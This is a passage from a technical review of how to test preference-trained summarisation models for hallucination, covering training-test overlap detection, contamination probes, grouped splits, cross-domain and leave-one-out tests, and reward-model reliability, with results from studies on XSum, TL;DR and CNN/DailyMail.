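| Louvre have walked out | No |
| have walked out over | Yes, in the Eiffel Tower summary |
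| walked out over pay | Yes, in the Eiffel Tower summary |

Three of the six match, so the overlap is 50%, although neither training summary is about a strike at the Louvre.

Short sequences match stock phrases, while long ones miss a copy in which someone has changed every tenth word. Developers have used 13-word sequences for GPT-3, 8-token sequences for Llama 3, and 50-character sequences for GPT-4. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found it hard to defend any single length. It is safer to try several lengths and read a sample of the matches at each.

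The same count works on whole documents, which is useful because test documents from a hospital or law firm usually have no reference summaries. Disclaimers, form headings and standard clauses should be removed before counting, or every contract will appear to overlap with every other.

### Reworded copies and reports of the same event

The sentence "Louvre employees strike in dispute about wages" describes the same event as the test summary but shares no four-word sequence with it. Finding such cases requires embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as vectors and measures how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

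Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find the training items closest to each problem in two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP. They then used a language model to identify which items in a sample of the closest 0.1% were rewordings of the same problem. Between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, but almost none were at the low end of the sample. A high similarity score is therefore a reason to read a pair before deciding whether to delete it.

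One study found at least one reworded duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem, and some of these duplicates were in the preference pairs for DPO. No published filter it tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a faster alternative for very large corpora, which searches for approximately matching word sequences. It lists 36 test items that only the approximate search flagged, and manual checks confirmed that several were the same content in different words.

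Reworded copies of test material can enter training data unintentionally. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) points to online discussions that rephrase test questions, and to distillation, in which one model trains on another's output. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that because of such rewording, removing exact duplicates does not remove contamination. News is probably at least as exposed as programming problems, since many websites rewrite each other's stories.

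Deciding how much of the test set to delete is harder. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by just as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Training on the most similar items that were not duplicates left accuracy between 65% and 69%. Similarity of subject therefore had little effect by itself, and an evaluator probably doesn't need to delete every article that shares a subject with the training data. But if only the matched documents are deleted, scores on the remaining documents may still be inflated, because training on the matched ones helps with the rest. Results on two other benchmarks were less consistent, and all three benchmarks measured accuracy on reasoning or code, not hallucination.

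Reports of the same event need a separate search. Two newspapers can cover the Louvre strike with different wording and emphasis, yet share the union's name, the number of staff and the date. One practical method is to extract names, places and dates from every document, pair documents that share several uncommon ones and appeared within a few days of each other, and read the pairs. This method will miss some matching reports, particularly when a story runs for months.

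### Splitting by group instead of at random

A random split almost guarantees that some test documents cover the same events as training documents. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, note that most summarisation datasets are random partitions of a single collection. XSum puts about 90% of its BBC articles in the training set. If one other article covers the same event as a test article, it has roughly a 90% chance of being in the training set. If three others do, the chance that at least one is in the training set is about 99.9%.

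The alternative is to put everything about an event, by an author or from a publisher on the same side of the split. Grouping by event stops the model learning the facts of a test article from another report. Grouping by author stops it learning the test author's writing habits, and grouping by publisher does the same for house style. The InstructGPT study similarly split its data by customer. One grouping doesn't replace the others, since a split by publisher still lets the model train on one newspaper's account of the Louvre strike and be tested on another's.

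Grouped splits also reduce the amount of independent evidence. A thousand test articles from two publishers still sample only two publishers. People evaluating a finished model can't change how its developer split the data, but they can choose test documents from publishers, authors and events that don't appear in that data.

### Choubey and colleagues' experiments

The evaluator should report results separately for each level of overlap that remains. Choubey and colleagues did this for four datasets: XSum, CNN and Daily Mail news, WikiHow instructions, and SAMSum chats. For each test article, they calculated the percentage of four-word sequences in the reference summary that also appeared in any training summary, as in the Louvre example. They then grouped the test articles by this percentage. XSum had twelve groups, ranging from 690 articles with 0–5% overlap to 819 with over 70%.

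They tested BART and three other summarisation models, PEGASUS, BRIO and REINA. One measure was ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with the reference summary. The others counted entities, such as names, places and dates:

- **Entity recall** is the percentage of entities in the generated summary that appear in both the reference summary and the article.
- **Remembered entities** are the percentage that appear in the reference summary but not in the article.
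- **Entity precision** is the percentage that appear in the article, whether or not the reference summary has them.

ROUGE-2 was up to five times as high in the most similar group as in the least similar, and entity recall was up to 1.2 times as high. The largest ROUGE-2 difference was on XSum. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries mostly copy from the text, ROUGE-2 was about 1.5 times as high. An average over the whole test set would hide these differences. REINA, which retrieves a similar training article and adds its summary to the input, beat PEGASUS on XSum overall but not on the least similar articles.

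Familiar test items can make a model look better than it is, even as it hallucinates more. On XSum, all four models included more remembered entities as overlap rose, and their entity precision fell. For REINA, the percentage of remembered entities more than tripled between the least and most similar groups. A remembered entity raises ROUGE-2 because the reference summary contains it, even though the article does not mention it, which makes it a hallucination.

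Summarisation models can hallucinate entities that appeared in their training data. Choubey and colleagues gave XSum-trained models a CNN article about the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. BART, BRIO and PEGASUS all wrote that the investigation was about Russian interference in the 2016 election. XSum's training summaries mention the Russia investigation repeatedly, and the phrase would probably have been correct for a BBC article from that period.

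#### Limiting repetition

To test whether repetition was the cause, they built smaller training sets in which no four-word sequence appeared more than a fixed number of times. On XSum, a limit of 2 left about 44,000 of the 204,000 training summaries, and a limit of 25 left 136,000. They trained BART on three random versions of each set.

With the strictest limit, BART reached up to 95% of the full-data model's ROUGE-2 on the least similar articles, using about a fifth of the training data. The extra summaries mainly helped on test articles that resembled them. On the least similar XSum articles, they also lowered entity precision without increasing remembered entities, which means the model added more names and dates that were in neither the article nor the reference summary. The behaviour that raised scores on familiar articles apparently caused these errors.

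The sets with more repetition were also larger, so Choubey and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of summaries. The least repetitive set again gave the best ROUGE-2 on the least similar articles, and the more repetitive sets gave a better average. This controls for size in the ROUGE-2 results but not in the entity results.

BRIO is especially relevant here because it is a form of preference training. It trains a summariser to assign higher probability to its candidate summaries with higher ROUGE scores. Choubey and colleagues gave two versions the same SFT on all the data, then limited repetition only in the ranking stage of one. Three of the researchers counted hallucinated facts in summaries of 100 recent CNN articles. Among the XSum-trained models, the version with limited repetition had fewer hallucinations on 19 articles, the other version had fewer on 7, and they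 tied on the other 74.

That result is a direct count of hallucinations on documents from a different publisher and a later period. If the two versions were equally faithful, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The corresponding results were 9 against 8 for BRIO trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and 17 against 13 and 7 against 2 for the models with SFT alone. None of those differences is convincing by itself. Limiting repetition during preference training may therefore help most where the reference summaries contain many unsupported facts, as XSum's do.

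#### Editing the source document

Remembered entities are sometimes true, so Choubey and colleagues tested whether they do any harm by changing the documents. They listed the 2,000 entities that XSum's training summaries mention most often, sampled 50 that also appeared in test summaries, and edited the matching articles. For example, they changed the date of a painting completed in 1602 to 1802. A summary that then called the painting 19th-century was correct, one that called it 17th-century was wrong, and one that gave no age had omitted the fact. When an article did not contain the relevant fact, they added a new version of it.

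They made two edits for each of the 50 entities and tested three models at each repetition limit, giving 300 cases per row. The final column is calculated from their figures.

| Repetition limit | Correct | Left out | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of summaries that gave the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 28.7% | 45% |
| 10 | 40.3% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 42% |
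| 25 | 45.0% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 39% |
| None | 34.3% | 29.7% | 36.0% | 51% |

The model trained on everything was wrong most often, and about half of its summaries that mentioned the fact got it wrong. The strictest limit gave the fewest errors, but largely because that model left the fact out so often. Among summaries that mentioned the fact, a limit of 25 gave the lowest error rate. The wrong summaries contradict the document, so they are hallucinations under any definition. The percentages don't apply to ordinary articles, because Choubey and colleagues deliberately chose the entities that a model was most likely to have memorised.

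### When overlap raises or lowers the hallucination rate

Overlap raises the hallucination rate when the training summaries contain facts missing from their articles and the model learns to add such facts. This happens with XSum, so deleting the overlapping articles from its test set would probably lower both ROUGE and the hallucination rate, making the model look worse at summarising but more faithful. The generalisation gap could even be negative, because a model might add fewer remembered facts when summarising unfamiliar news than when summarising the BBC articles it trained on.

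Overlap lowers the hallucination rate when what the model has learned agrees with the test document. If it trained on a faithful summary of one report about the Louvre strike, it is more likely to describe the strike correctly when summarising another. It should also do well on a document from its own preference pairs, because it has already learned to avoid particular errors on that document. Choubey and colleagues did not measure this effect, which is inferred from how the training works. They found that only about 0.6% of entities in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were remembered, so the mechanism that raises the rate on XSum was almost absent there.

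Two invented test sets show how much this can matter. In both, 30% of the documents overlap with the training data.

| Training summaries | Rate on overlapping documents | Rate on the rest | Rate on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often contain unsupported facts | 14% | 6% | 8.4% |
| Faithful to their documents | 2% | 8% | 6.2% |

Removing the overlap lowers the hallucination rate from 8.4% to 6% in one case and raises it from 6.2% to 8% in the other. If a developer reports only the rate after removal, readers cannot tell whether it rose or fell. They can tell if the developer reports the rate at each level of overlap, provided each group has enough documents.

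The groups may also differ in subject or length, so the evaluator needs each group's hallucination rate from before preference training. If preference training lowered the rate by 12 percentage points in the most similar group and 2 in the least similar, the improvement is mostly confined to familiar material. If the rate fell by about the same amount in both, overlap is not a good explanation for the gain.

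The direction of the effect also depends on whether the judge accepts additions that are true but not in the article. A judge that does would accept many of the facts a model adds from memory to summaries of old BBC articles, but not those it adds to summaries of later news, because they are out of date.

### Why removing overlap barely changed PEGASUS's scores

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller effect in the paper that introduced the PEGASUS model. They compared the reference summaries in four test sets with every page in C4, one of the model's pre-training corpora. For each summary and page, they calculated the share of the summary's two-word sequences that also appeared on the page. They then removed test items whose best match reached 80%, or 100% in a stricter version, and scored the model again.

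Only XSum had much overlap, at 15% to 20% of test items, close to the 15.49% that Dodge and colleagues found by exact matching. Removing those items changed ROUGE scores by no more than 1%. Zhang and colleagues also read the items with a 100% match and found the model's summaries very different from the human ones, so there was no clear sign of memorisation.

This rules out a large advantage for the removed items. If 15% of the test set overlapped and removing it lowered the average by 1%, those items would have scored only about 7% higher than the rest. That is far below fivefold, but the two studies measured different kinds of overlap. Zhang and colleagues looked for overlap with web pages from pre-training, which were among 350 million others. Choubey and colleagues looked for overlap with the summaries that the model was later trained to imitate, where a repeated phrase affects its output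 much more directly.

The two studies also defined overlap differently. Zhang and colleagues counted a summary as overlapping only if most of it appeared on one page, while Choubey and colleagues counted fragments scattered across the whole training set. By the two-word measure, the Louvre summary's best match is the Eiffel Tower summary, which contains six of its eight two-word sequences, or 75%. The 80% filter would therefore keep the Louvre summary, even though half its four-word sequences appear in the training data. The XSum items that Zhang and colleagues kept could likewise still share a great deal with XSum's training summaries, so we would expect a small change in the average.

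Neither result shows how pre-training overlap affects hallucination. ROUGE could stay the same even if a model replaced names supported by the source document with names memorised from its training data, as long as both appeared in the reference summary.

### Testing models with undisclosed training data

Evaluators without access to the training data have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the name of a dataset, the name of the split and the beginning of an item, then asked the model to complete the item. They took ten items from each split and treated the split as contaminated if the model reproduced one exactly or two nearly exactly. For comparison, they also used a version of the prompt without the dataset's name.

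GPT-4 reproduced at least one XSum test item exactly. For GPT-3.5, human readers found two near-exact matches in the XSum test split, but the automatic check, which used GPT-4 to compare the texts, missed them. Golchin and Surdeanu also deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, including XSum, and the method detected all three. They report accuracy between 92% and 100%, measured as agreement with people who read the same completions, because nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data.

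These models are now several generations old, but the method still has the same limits. A negative result from ten items is weak evidence, because if a model has memorised 5% of a test set, ten random items will include a memorised one only about 40% of the time. A model may also refuse to reproduce copyrighted text that it has memorised. And it may have learned from a document without being able to reproduce it, which is enough to affect a summary.

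A model can complete a passage word for word even if that exact passage was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some of these passages had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others followed a pattern that was easy to continue, such as counting. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, cut the figure to about 1%. For a summarisation test, a completed passage is a useful warning because near-duplicates are also overlap, but it does not prove that the developer trained on the test set itself.

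Membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it, without needing the model to recite it. But models can often predict ordinary text well without having trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that the false-positive rate of such tests usually can't be soundly estimated, because no one knows how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it. It makes exceptions for watermarked data, for extracting the text and for canaries, which are random strings planted in a document before anyone collects it. If a hospital generates 1,000 such strings and plants one, a model that wasn't trained on the document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that string as the most predictable. This works only for documents that the hospital marked in advance, and ranking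 the strings requires access to the model's probabilities.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces CoDeC, a newer method that tests whole datasets. It places examples from a dataset in the prompt and uses their effect on the model to judge whether the model was trained on that dataset. The paper reports an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a dataset from the training data almost always scored higher than an unseen one. Training on related or synthetic data can also raise the score. This helps when checking whether a kind of document is familiar to the model, but it means that a high score can't identify which documents the model saw.

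*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) tests current closed models for contamination using only their text output. It raises the possibility that these models now reason too well for such tests to distinguish a remembered passage from one they worked out. It also notes that the tests are hard to evaluate, because no one outside the models' developers knows which texts were in the training data.

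*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that auditors record what they searched for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and assessed false positives, and how much time passed between the test set's release and the model's training cutoff. It adds that every detection method can find only past contamination, and none can certify that a test set will stay clean. A developer can train the model's next version on documents that passed every check this month, which is one reason to keep test sets private.

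## Testing on a different kind of document

Removing test documents that overlap with the training set leaves ones that are new to the model, but they may still be the kind it trained on. In a cross-domain test, the developer trains the model on one kind of document, such as Reddit posts, and then has it summarise another, such as news articles.

Both tests have to include the model from just before preference training. Without it, a higher hallucination rate on the new documents could mean either that the improvement from preference training didn't carry over or that the documents are harder to summarise.

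The target kind of document also has to be kept out of every training stage. Suppose a model is trained with SFT on news and then with preference training on Reddit posts. Testing it on news shows whether the effects of preference training carry over to a kind of document the model saw during SFT. That may be useful to a developer, but it is a poor guide to how the model will handle unfamiliar documents such as a hospital's notes.

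### How different the documents should be

Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *DomainSum*, sort the differences between documents into three levels and provide five domains at each.

| Level | What changes | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | Content, format and structure | News, academic papers, Reddit posts, chats, how-to guides |
| Style | The publisher, with news throughout | CNN, Fox News, New York Daily News, New York Times, Washington Post |
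| Topic | The subject, with CNN news throughout | Soccer, crime, family, media, law |

They compared the domains on length, variety of wording and how much the reference summaries copy from the source documents. One measure, density, is the sum of the squared lengths of the copied fragments, divided by the length of the summary. A ten-word summary copied in one piece scores 10 (100 ÷ 10), and one made of two separate five-word fragments scores 5 (50 ÷ 10). Genres differed most on these measures, publishers less and topics least.

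Vocabulary followed a slightly different pattern. Yuan and Zhang compared the 10,000 most frequent words in each domain and found that different publishers always shared more than 75% of them, while different genres mostly shared less than 60%. The overlap between topics varied, so a change of topic is not always the mildest test.

Differences in how much summaries copy from their documents probably matter most for hallucination. Among the five genres, CNN/DailyMail had the reference summaries closest in wording to their documents. A model that avoids hallucination by copying may hallucinate more on documents that need more rewriting. Yuan and Zhang did not test this, because they scored summaries by similarity to the references and did not count hallucinations.

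The right level depends on where the model will be used. A newspaper that buys a summariser trained on a rival's articles needs a test across publishers, while a law firm buying the same model needs one across genres. A genre test is the hardest to interpret, because length, vocabulary, format and copying all change at once. If the hallucination rate jumps between Reddit posts and court rulings, any of these changes could be the cause.

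Narrower tests can help find the cause. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) split the TL;DR collection of Reddit posts in three ways. They trained models on posts shorter than 245 words and tested them on longer ones, trained on posts with more negative sentiment and tested on the rest, and trained on posts from a relationships forum and tested on posts from all the others. They applied each split to both the SFT data and the preference data, so neither training set included the held-out kind of post.

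Changing the sentiment or forum barely affected the quality of the SFT models' summaries, but changing the length lowered it. The judge was a reward model trained on human preferences, so the result concerns general quality rather than hallucination specifically. Evaluators still have reason to test long documents from the source domain before attributing a poor result to an unfamiliar genre.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

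A test with one source domain and one target domain may reflect something peculiar to that pair. In a leave-one-out test, the developer trains on all the available domains except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats the process until each domain has had its turn. With five genres, this takes five rounds of SFT and five of preference training. The hallucination rates might look like this (the figures are invented):

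| Genre left out of training | Before preference training | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 14% | 9% | 5 points |
| Academic papers | 38% | 35% | 3 points |
| Reddit posts | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| Chats | 30% | 31% | −1 point |
| How-to guides | 16% | 11% | 5 points |
| Average | 24% | 19.6% | 4.4 points |

Preference training did nothing for chats and little for academic papers, so the 4.4-point average makes the benefit look more dependable than it is. A hospital whose notes resemble none of the five kinds of document should expect a result somewhere in the range of those five, or possibly outside it, and should not plan around the average.

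Leave-one-out results will often look better than results from a single source domain, because four genres cover more of what a model needs to summarise an unfamiliar document. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes" (2026)* offers some theoretical support from outside summarisation by proving, for a simplified model of problem solving, that SFT handles unfamiliar problems well if the methods they need were common enough in the training data. The leave-one-out design is also closer to commercial practice, because companies usually train summarisers on a mixture of genres.

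The domains have to be properly separate. Leaving out CNN but keeping Fox News removes only one publisher, so the model still trains on news. Only someone who controls the training can run the full design, but an outside evaluator with a finished model can do part of it by testing several target domains and reporting each one separately.

### From Reddit posts to news

The most common cross-domain test for preference-trained summarisers is to train a model on Reddit posts from TL;DR and test it on news articles from CNN/DailyMail. The test began with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on the Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, and used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. They then had the models summarise the news articles without any training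 on news.

Hired labellers scored the news summaries from 1 to 7. The table gives average overall quality, with the 6.7-billion-parameter version of each OpenAI model.

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, with example summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT, then human feedback, on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
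| SFT on CNN/DailyMail | 300 | 5.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

SFT on Reddit posts seems to have made this model slightly worse at summarising news, though the 1.3-billion-parameter version improved a little. Preference training then added 0.84 points. Comparing the final model only with the pre-trained one would have shown a gain of 0.65 points and hidden the apparent decline after SFT.

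Some of the 0.84-point gain comes from length, because the preference-trained model wrote summaries 38% longer and labellers tended to prefer longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that quality rose by 0.38 points per extra 100 characters for the SFT model and 0.87 for the preference-trained one. At those rates, the extra 48 characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or roughly a fifth to a half of the gain.

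#### The accuracy ratings

The labellers rated accuracy separately. A summary could score at most 5 if it contained anything, however small, that was missing from the document or contradicted it. A 7 meant the summary had no incorrect statements or misleading implications. The share of summaries scoring 5 or less is therefore a rough hallucination rate, although a summary that was misleading in some other way could also score that low. The average accuracy score, like an average AlignScore, can't be read as a rate.

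Stiennon and colleagues released their ratings for Reddit posts and news. An evaluator can use them to calculate this share for the SFT and preference-trained models in each domain, which would give the four rates a cross-domain test needs.

On Reddit posts, the preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT models on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, with the largest advantage in coverage. That fits the labellers' instructions for comparing summaries, which ranked accuracy third, below capturing the essence of the post and expressing it clearly. In one difficult case, chosen because labellers disagreed, four of seven preferred a summary claiming that a bride had doubts about trying on wedding dresses, which she had not said. The other summary was accurate but missed the point of her post.

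#### Separating the stages of training

Kirk and colleagues repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to find out which stage of training determined how well the model transferred. They compared the SFT model with two methods that use a reward model, RLHF and best-of-16. In best-of-16, the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 compared each method's summary with the reference, and the win rate was the percentage of documents for which GPT-4 chose the method's summary.

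Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. Because the drops were similar, best-of-16 kept almost all of its percentage-point lead over SFT on news, and RLHF kept most of its lead.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalises better than SFT, especially when the test data differ a lot from the training data. The evidence that the advantage is larger on very different data comes from a separate experiment on following instructions. In the summarisation test, RLHF produced better summaries than SFT, but its drop in quality from familiar to unfamiliar documents was not clearly smaller.

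### Comparing training methods

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used newer models and more training methods. They started from the pre-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and compared SFT alone with five kinds of preference training:

- **DPO** learns from pairs of better and worse summaries.
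- **KTO** learns from single summaries labelled desirable or undesirable.
- **ORPO** combines SFT and preference training in one stage, without a reference model.
- **PPO**, the usual algorithm for RLHF, has the model write new summaries and a reward model score them.
- **GRPO** has the model write several summaries of each document and rewards those that score above the group's average.

DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of examples. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which keep generating new summaries as the model changes.

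Stiennon and colleagues had collected the Reddit preferences. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against the reference, with the order randomised. The prompt's criterion was which summary better covered the most important points without irrelevant details, and it did not mention unsupported statements.

The next table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned only on Reddit data. Higher win rates are better, so the gap is the Reddit score minus the news score. The last three columns compare each method with SFT, and the retained gain is the gain on news divided by the gain on Reddit.

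| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | – | – | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 30.30 | 22.02 | 73% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 3.00 | 22.71 | 757% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −15.27 | 23.62 | −155% |

#### Why the gap misleads

DPO and GRPO are only 0.69 points apart on news, so someone choosing a model to summarise news would have little reason to prefer either. DPO has the larger gap because it does 27 points better than GRPO on Reddit posts, so the gap is hardly a weakness. Karouzos and colleagues, however, read it as a sign that DPO specialises too heavily in the source domain, and they credit GRPO with preventing this.

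Most of that gap also existed before DPO. The SFT model already scored 23.50 points lower on news than on Reddit, and the pre-trained model scored 29.01 points lower. DPO widened the SFT model's gap by 8.28 points but also raised its win rate on news by 22.02 points. The paper's conclusion that offline methods "fail to transfer" without some training on the target domain is therefore too strong for this result.

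A model can narrow the gap by getting worse. PPO lost 15 points on Reddit, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to unstable training and forgetting. Even without any gain on news, that loss would have narrowed PPO's gap from 23.50 to 8.23.

#### Why the ratio fails

The retained gain is informative for DPO, where about 73% of a large improvement carried over. For GRPO it is 757%, because the calculation divides by the gain on Reddit, which was only 3 points. If the SFT model had scored one point higher on Reddit, the figure would have been 1,136%, and one point lower would have made it 568%. The choice of test documents can easily cause a one-point difference.

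PPO's win rate on news rose by more than DPO's or GRPO's. Its ratio of −155% is negative only because its Reddit score fell, and does not mean that training harmed the model on news. If both scores had fallen, the ratio would have been positive, which could make a model that got worse on both look like a success. An evaluator should therefore leave out the retained reduction when the hallucination rate on source documents has barely changed.

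It isn't clear why reinforcement learning on Reddit posts helped so much more with news than with Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that offline methods keep reinforcing whatever distinguishes a fixed set of Reddit preferences, while online methods learn from a changing set of summaries. That may be part of the reason, but the training data can matter as much as the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization (2025)* found that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar decision-making tasks when it was trained on more varied prompts.

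### Training on the target domain

Karouzos and colleagues also tested ways of adapting the model to news without human preferences for news. The simplest was to include CNN/DailyMail articles and their reference summaries in SFT. SFT alone on a mixture of Reddit and news raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.07 to 57.31, nearly as high as DPO reached using only Reddit data.

The order of training mattered too. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a win rate of 56.40 on news, but the reverse order gave only 35.22. Karouzos and colleagues think late training on news eroded summarising skills the model had learned from Reddit.

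#### Pseudo-labelling

The most effective strategy was pseudo-labelling, in which a larger "teacher" model supplies the missing preferences. The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each news article. Each became the preferred summary in a pair, with the CNN/DailyMail reference as the rejected one. The smaller model was then trained on the teacher's summaries with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and on the pairs with preference training.

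| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO, original Reddit data | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| SFT and DPO, teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| SFT and DPO, teacher's summaries of news | 95.79 | 78.50 |
| SFT only, teacher's summaries of news | 95.70 | 83.37 |

The row for the teacher's Reddit summaries separates the effect of the teacher from the effect of training on news. Replacing the original Reddit data with the teacher's summaries added 4.79 points on news, so a good teacher helps a little whatever the subject. Having the teacher summarise news instead added another 15.62 points. SFT on the teacher's news summaries scored higher without DPO than with it, so the preference training did not contribute to the high score on news.

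Training on a tenth of the teacher's news data worked almost as well, with a win rate of 77.08 for DPO. The model may therefore be learning mainly the teacher's format and style, which take few examples to pick up. The judge, GPT-5-nano, also favoured that style, preferring the teacher's news summary to the reference in 96.5% of the 200 pairs checked. A smaller model that imitates the teacher will do well with that judge even if its summaries are no more faithful.

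#### Uniform summaries and inherited errors

The adapted models' summaries often followed a template. Those of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began with "The article discusses" and then reported what the author or article recommended, described or suggested. Phrases from this template appeared in about 10% of the adapted models' summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5%, but in only about 0.2% of the Reddit-trained models' summaries and 0.2% of the human references.

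Summaries of the same article became more alike as well. Karouzos and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries per article and measured how far they differed in meaning. The score fell from 0.24 for DPO on Reddit data to 0.07 for DPO on the teacher's news summaries. The summaries also contradicted each other less. The researchers take this as a sign of consistent factual retrieval, but 16 summaries can agree and all repeat the same mistake. The template might even cause hallucinations, because "The author argues" is unsupported when the article is a plain news report with no argument.

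The adapted model can also inherit the teacher's hallucinations, which Karouzos and colleagues warn is inevitable to some extent. Their procedure marks every teacher summary as preferred without checking it against the article. With about 287,000 articles and three summaries of each, it could produce up to 861,000 pairs. As a hypothetical example, if 6% of the teacher's summaries contained hallucinations, about 52,000 pairs would train the smaller model to favour a summary containing one, sometimes over a faithful reference.

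Checking the teacher's summaries for unsupported statements before training would reduce this risk. Ye and colleagues' filter, which kept a pair only if two metrics agreed on the better summary, could do this if the metrics work on the new kind of document. A developer who uses pseudo-labelling also needs another target domain for testing, because news is no longer unfamiliar to the adapted model.

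### Whether the reward model works on new documents

A reward model learns people's preferences from summaries of a limited range of documents, and it may judge summaries of other kinds of documents less accurately. The usual check is to collect human preferences between summaries of the new kind of document and count how often the reward model gives the preferred summary the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time, and disagreement between people sets a practical upper limit on accuracy.

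On this measure, reward models trained on Reddit posts did well on news. Stiennon and colleagues' larger model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news pairs, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). Their smaller model agreed on 62.4%. The score of Kirk and colleagues' reward model fell from 75.8% on Reddit to 71.6% on news, but people also agreed less about news summaries, so the model may not have become any worse.

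Kirk and colleagues found the same gap for best-of-16 as for the SFT model, which supports that reading. If the reward model had been poor at judging news, it would have chosen badly among the 16 summaries, and the best-of-16 gap would have been larger than the SFT model's.

A model trained with DPO gives each summary $y$ an implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho(y)$, where $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied the summary's probability. The DPO loss compares the implicit rewards of the two summaries in a pair. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can calculate these rewards for pairs from any domain. Suppose DPO on Reddit posts has made a faithful summary of a court ruling twice as likely and an unfaithful one three times as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are about 0.07 and 0.11, so the unfaithful summary gets the higher reward, even if the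 implicit reward ranks nearly every Reddit pair correctly.

This kind of mistake has different consequences for the two types of reward model. In the runs that used only Reddit data, the separate reward model never scored a news summary during training, so its weakness on news could not affect the summariser's training. That weakness would matter if a developer used the reward model to select news summaries, as in best-of-16, or ran reinforcement learning on news articles. DPO's implicit reward measures how training changed the summariser's probabilities, so if it ranks pairs from a new domain badly, training has shifted those probabilities in the wrong direction on those documents.

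#### Testing sensitivity to errors

Agreement with human preferences does not show whether a reward model can detect hallucinations. Stiennon and colleagues ran a test closer to hallucination detection by swapping the roles of people in reference summaries, so that the person who did something became the person it was done to. Their larger reward model preferred the original summary 97.2% of the time. However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the new version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

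The same approach would work on unfamiliar documents. An evaluator could take faithful summaries of court rulings, swap the claimant and the defendant in each, and count how often the reward model scores the original higher. If the figure fell from 97% on Reddit posts to 70% on rulings, the reward model would be unreliable at detecting when a summary of a ruling reverses the parties. For a DPO model, the evaluator would compare the implicit rewards of the two versions.

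Even an accurate reward model can stop being useful if training optimises too strongly for its scores. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This would probably happen sooner on documents where the reward model was less accurate from the start.

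### Win rates and hallucination

For news, Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. report win rates against reference summaries. A summary can beat the reference because it covers more of the article, even if it gets a date wrong. So we can't tell from a rise from 36% to 58% whether the model hallucinated less or more on news.

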